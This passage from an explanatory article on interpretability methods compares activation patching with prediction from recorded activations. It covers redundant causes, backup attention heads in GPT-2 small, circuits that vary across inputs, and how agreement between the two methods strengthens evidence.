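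More varied text might reveal the influence of a component that was previously constant. Patching between two English sentences would also miss the French feature, because it is 0 in both. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, therefore recommends switching on inactive components as well as removing active ones.

The counting models provide a less artificial example of activations that affect the answer but predict little. In their middle layers, patching the parts that represent the objects changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count. These parts may hold an intermediate signal that later layers turn into a count, or they may hold the count in a form that the probes cannot read, and patching does not show which.

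### When removing a cause changes nothing

So far, intervention has mostly been the better guide to what affects what. But it can fail when an effect has several sufficient causes, such as two attention heads that are each enough to produce the right answer. Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. Removing one throw at a time suggests that neither throw broke the bottle, because the other rock still breaks it.

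Something similar can happen when a network's response levels off. Suppose that two neurons each add 4 to the input of a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 as its input grows. With both active, the input is 8 and the output is 0.9997. Removing either neuron alone lowers the output to 0.982, while removing both lowers it to 0.5. The separate effects add up to only about 0.04, but the joint effect is about 0.5, so a researcher who removes one neuron at a time could dismiss both.

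Prediction may do better here. If the two neurons vary in activity, either one will help predict the output, although conditioning on one could again hide the other's contribution. It is unclear how often language models have this kind of redundancy. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated such simultaneous causes in a large language model, and that components' effects usually add up, so researchers can detect each one separately.

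A chain of real effects may also have no effect from one end to the other. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, a path of real effects on a circuit map doesn't show that the component at the start affects the output.

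But requiring every component to affect the output can hide the local links through which a model builds its intermediate results. Predictive maps include these links from the start. Mueller looked at a circuit that Samuel Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. The circuit included a layer-3 feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that led to this feature. When Mueller used the feature's own activation as the target instead of the model's answer, the same search found earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, and then for increasing sequences.

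### Heads that take over after a removal

The backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit can make the name movers seem unimportant, because they compensate when researchers disable them.

*Slaying the Hydra* found that patching the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When the researchers repeated the test with later components held at their normal values, so that these could not respond to the change, the name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60.

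Both sets of results are correct. The ordinary test measures what the model would lose if the heads failed, while the test with other components held fixed measures what the heads contribute when nothing compensates for them. Recordings of normal runs can't show how strongly a backup would respond, because it doesn't take over until something else has failed.

The paper's search method, JuntaLearner, uses this idea to test heads jointly:

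1. It draws sets of heads at random, favouring those that have done well so far.
2. It patches all the heads in a set together, and can hold some later heads at their normal values.
3. It uses gradients to make heads in damaging sets more likely to appear again.
4. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them, then ranks the heads.

Patching a large set of heads can reveal the joint effect of a head and its backup, because the set can include both. Training on large sets gave better circuits than training on single heads in all three models. Holding later heads fixed lowered every measure of circuit quality on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers applied it to all eligible heads. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other measures.

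The overall improvement was also modest. On a measure of how much performance the model loses when researchers patch its circuit, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 with one configuration per model and 0.67 when tuned for each task, compared with 0.64 for exact patching of one head at a time. Interactions matter for understanding the name movers, but ignoring them did not make the rankings much worse on average. JuntaLearner's speed advantage is greatest in large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching took 97.

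### Different inputs, different circuits

Patching results depend on the sentences and replacement values used, so the circuits built from them can change too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, cite earlier findings that corrupting the input differently can change which components appear in a circuit, and that a circuit found with one sentence template may not work for paraphrases. They propose a method that needs no corrupted sentences for its search. It uses 100 examples of a task, with five paraphrases of each, and looks for gradient patterns that the examples share.

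On the name-completion task, the method's ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the published circuit, as did EAP-IG's. The method's rankings were also comparable to those of the EAP methods on other tasks in GPT-2 small. This suggests that researchers can find important heads without building matched pairs, although Zhang and colleagues still used patching to judge the rankings.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how much circuits change with the input. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the model sees a series of words, then the start of the same series again, and has to continue it. They used four sets of words grouped by frequency, from rare to very common, and one mixed set. For each model and set, they ran the ACDC search on three separate samples, which produced 75 circuits.

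In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, slightly more than the 36.6% shared by two from different bands. Most of the variation therefore came from rerunning the search on new examples rather than from how common the words were.

Yet the circuits worked almost equally well on one another's examples. On a different sample from the same band, a circuit averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own sample, depending on the model. Connections that appeared in only one band helped 81–97% as much on the other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from many interchangeable circuits that carry out the same computation.

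This might only mean that their tests couldn't detect real differences, so they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests correctly showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The tests could still have missed small differences in the copying task.

How important the same connections appeared depended heavily on the replacement value. In the largest model, adding the connections specific to one band to those shared by all five sets of words raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points when the rest of the model had corrupted activations, 14.1 points when it had average activations, and 0.4 points when it had zeros. The result with zeros is weak evidence about the connections themselves, because zeros left the larger models barely able to do the task.

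Some replacement values create states that the model never reaches on its own. Mueller describes a pair of neurons whose joint activations lie evenly around a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no input produces. If later layers have learned to respond only to points on the circle, their response to the centre may reveal nothing about how the model normally works.

Using activations from another real sentence avoids this problem, but it can still create an unnatural combination, with one head responding to "Sally" while the rest of the model responds to "John". Prediction from recordings avoids such combinations because every state it uses occurred during normal operation.

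### Which circuit is the real one?

These results make it hard to speak of "the" circuit for a behaviour. A network has only one full computational graph, but a circuit is a simplified account of that graph, and several accounts can be equally accurate. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe earlier work in which Maxime Méloux and colleagues listed every possible explanation of small networks that compute logical functions. Méloux's team found multiple circuits that made no errors, and multiple interpretations of each.

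More demanding tests can rule out some of the alternatives. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* studied a small network in which several circuits scored perfectly on tests of whether each was sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. One set of nodes scored best when the researcher also tested whether the rest of the network could produce or disrupt the behaviour. But different sets of connections between those nodes still had identical scores, so the tests did not identify the connections that a Granger-style map is supposed to supply.

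Reporting the connections that several searches share is more defensible, but it requires a judgement about how many searches a connection must appear in. In the largest Pythia model, the connections that appeared for all five sets of words recovered only about 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Connections that appeared for at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. If a model has several equivalent routes, each search may find a different one, so keeping only the connections that appear every time can discard routes the model needs.

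The result also depends on how the researcher tests the connections common to all five sets. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those that the search rejected. In the largest model, keeping them all raised the accuracy of the shared connections by 85 percentage points. A search can therefore seem to have found the right connections when it has found only the right components.

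### Is agreement stronger evidence?

Agreement between prediction and patching is stronger evidence than either alone if the two methods make different errors. In the earlier screening example, 50 of GPT-2 small's 9,504 cross-layer pairs of heads were real links, and regression flagged 40 of them along with 473 false ones. Suppose patching detects 90% of real links and wrongly flags 2% of the pairs that aren't links, and its errors are unrelated to the regression's.

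| Evidence | Real links reported | False links reported | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 40 | 473 | 8% |
| Patching alone | 45 | 189 | 19% |
| Both | 36 | 9 | 79% |

Requiring prediction and patching to agree makes the list of links far more accurate, though it loses 9 real links that patching alone would have found. In practice, some of the two methods' errors are probably unrelated. A common driver can cause an error in the regression without affecting the patch, and an unnatural replacement value can do the reverse.

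Other errors affect both prediction and intervention. If the researcher uses the same narrow set of sentences for both methods, both may find links that don't appear in other sentences. Both can also miss a real link, such as when an input to an exclusive-or has effects that cancel out on average.

A well-designed patch already shows that changing A changes B, so a regression adds little to that claim. The regression can add evidence that A varies with B on ordinary text, and that the patch's effect is therefore not just a product of an artificial change. It still doesn't show that A causes B's variation on that text.

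In the common-driver example, the regression coefficient from X to Y was 0.8, all of it due to Z. Suppose X also has a small effect, so that raising X by 1 raises Y by 0.1. The coefficient becomes 0.9, while an accurate intervention gives 0.1. Both methods find a link, but eight ninths of the coefficient comes from Z. A researcher can detect this by comparing the change in Y that the regression predicts with the change that patching X produces.
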